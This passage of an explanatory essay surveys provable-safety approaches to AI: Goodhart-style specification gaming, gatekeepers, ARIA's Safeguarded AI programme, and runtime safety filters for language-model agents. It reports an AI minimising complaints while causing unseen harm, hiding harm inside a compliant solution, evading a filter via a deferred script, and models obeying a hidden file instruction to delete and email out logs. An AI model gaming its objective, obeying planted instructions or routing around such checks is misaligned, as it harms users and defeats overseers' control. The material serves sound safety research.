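Harm is harder to define than a collision. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about borderline cases, and that the harmfulness of a piece of advice can depend on many facts about the world. A designer might therefore use a measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints. But an AI that minimises complaints may find ways to cause harm that nobody complains about, an example of *Goodhart's law*. The car in an earlier section hit the unmarked lorry by accident, whereas an AI that searches thoroughly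 for high-scoring plans is much more likely to find whatever the specification left out.

Ammann replies that the specification only has to list the unacceptable states in one particular setting, not describe everything people want. Dalrymple and colleagues add that safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, hitting a pedestrian is easy to define, even though nobody can write down exactly what it means to recognise one in an image.

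An AI might also hide something harmful in a solution that meets the specification. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that no other solution meets it, so that the AI can only give that solution or decline to answer. Few practical tasks have only one solution, so she also allows a looser limit on how much choice the AI has.

### An envelope that cannot be closed

The car's envelope covers a limited range of speeds, distances and road conditions, but an online agent can affect any machine connected to the internet. A commenter on Dickson's post shows why this is a problem even when only software is involved. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, because this depends only on the program. But proving that it never sends a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in a distant database server would need a model of every server the program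 might contact, including the bugs nobody has found.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, responds that engineers should design systems so that they can be verified. Hatfield-Dodds had argued that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans is far beyond present science. Omohundro instead proposes proving that the synthesis machine will make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. This makes the proof feasible, but the board still has to judge correctly which sequences are safe.

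Ammann also recommends monitoring the AI while it runs and switching to a backup controller if observations contradict the model. In the comments on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds objects that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were credible. But the guarantee holds only if the model is sound, and monitoring can show that the model is unsound, as happened when the team switched on a fan near the quadrotors. A more serious limitation is that a backup controller, though it can brake a car, cannot reverse a payment or undo the leak of a secret.

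A stronger objection, from Hatfield-Dodds, is that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that they are necessary. Ammann responds that many narrow guarantees could together protect power grids, supply chains and critical software. That would be valuable, but it would protect those systems from attacks by general-purpose AI without making the AI itself safe.

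### Where the programme stands in 2026

The main test of these ideas is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original aim, in 2024, was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries. The demonstrations were meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, a component that checks a proof before the AI's output can take effect.

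That aim has since changed. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building tools for modelling and verification. Ammann's predecessor had told ARIA (2025) that general models would probably soon acquire the necessary abilities anyway.

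ARIA also cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems and is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, partly to contain AI agents. The programme ends in late 2027. ARIA gives the urgency of the threat as one reason for the change, but proofs also have their best record in software. Ammann cites seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board.

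### Filters that predict failure

Researchers have built safety filters for language-model agents in small, closed settings. Most of these filters predict failure but cannot prove that it will not happen.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Refusal to Recovery* that refusing to act can itself be dangerous. For example, if an agent steering a car towards an obstacle stops responding, the car crashes. Their filter therefore learns both a safety value, like the one in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, and a fallback policy that tries to recover.

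The state is a numerical encoding of what the agent has recently read and written. The failure label comes from the simulated world, not from the text. For a shopping agent, the margin is how far the user's bank balance exceeds their monthly living costs. In simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, the filter detected unsafe behaviour more accurately than filters trained on proxy labels, with no loss in task performance. However, the safety value is a trained estimate. Its equation also averages over possible next observations instead of taking the worst one, as pruning does, so even an exact solution could permit rare failures.

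*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) applies reachability to the text a language model writes. The state is the model's internal representation of the text so far, and the fatal states are the representations of harmful answers. If the model always picks its most likely next word, each text has only one continuation, so the method can estimate how close that continuation comes to the harmful region. It uses this estimate to raise a warning or steer the model away. The hard part is labelling the harmful region, because the method would miss any harmful answer outside it.

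*ProbGuard* (2025) describes an agent's situation symbolically and learns how likely one situation is to follow another, so it can intervene before a predicted violation. Experiments with embodied agents and automated driving showed that this can improve safety while preserving task performance. But the learned probabilities describe a particular agent's behavior, so they may be wrong for an agent that replaces it.

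### A statistical guarantee for any language model

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) avoids this problem by modelling the environment instead of the agent. Its main test is a simulated file system. The state consists of four yes-or-no facts: whether the agent is in a protected directory, can write there, has received confirmation, and has issued a destructive command. There are five working commands and a sixth, HALT, which hands control to a human. In one fatal sequence, the agent gains write access to the production files before receiving confirmation, then changes or deletes them.

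Logs of earlier runs show how often each command led to each next state. Because these frequencies are uncertain, the method uses a set $C(s,a)$ of all the probability distributions that the data cannot rule out. Let $D(s)$ be the commands that the filter permits in state $s$, and $V_k(s)$ the bound on the chance of reaching a fatal state within $k$ commands. $V$ is always 1 in fatal states and 0 after a halt. Elsewhere it starts at 0, and the program repeats

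$$V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \; \max_{q \in C(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} q(s')\, V_{k-1}(s').$$

The earlier backups took the minimum over actions, on the assumption that the controller would choose the safest one. This backup takes the maximum, to cover the case where the language model chooses the most harmful action. The bound therefore holds for any model restricted to the permitted commands, and the calculation doesn't have to be repeated for a new model.

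Suppose a command has two possible outcomes, the logs contain 4,000 uses of it, and the proof must cover 96 combinations of state and command. For 95% confidence, the method allows the chance of the worse outcome to be up to 3.2 percentage points above its recorded frequency. If the logs have too few uses, the method allows any probability, including certain harm. The logs therefore don't need to contain any failures, but the designer must list every possible outcome of each command.

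Baheri and Wei built the filter from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never took a harmful route. The filter forbade only 4.2% of the 96 combinations and left no route to harm. Another filter, which treated the recorded frequencies as exact, also certified zero risk, but an adversarial controller running under it caused harm every time.

They then tested the filter on the scripted agent and six versions of small Qwen2.5 language models, with 150 runs each. In 39 of each controller's runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, the share of runs in which a controller caused harm ranged from 0% to 84.7%. With it, none of the 1,050 runs resulted in harm.

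The largest model had obeyed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 cases, and the filter blocked every attempt without reducing the model's success at its task. One medium-sized model completed its task in 38.7% of runs with the filter, compared with 3.3% without it. When the filter blocked its attempt to gain write access too early, it went back and obtained the confirmation it had skipped. One version of the smallest model never completed the task.

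The bound can be much higher than the true risk. In a separate test on a grid with known probabilities, it was 7.2% for one filter whose true worst-case risk was 0.9%. It was not too low in any of the 200 sets of logs that Baheri and Wei generated.

The guarantee holds only if the yes-or-no facts capture everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about confirmation, a statistical test detected the omission in four of the seven combinations it could check. But passing such a test cannot prove that the facts are complete. Suppose an agent writes a script that another program runs later. If neither the state nor the command records this, the script can delete the database without the agent ever issuing a forbidden command.

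The effects of small omissions can also add up over a task. If the forgotten history can shift each command's outcome probabilities by 2.5 percentage points, the bound for a ten-command task may rise by 25 points. The proof also assumes that halting is always safe. This is reasonable for an agent that edits a few files, but not for one that is halfway through moving a database or, as Pandya and colleagues point out, one that is driving a car.
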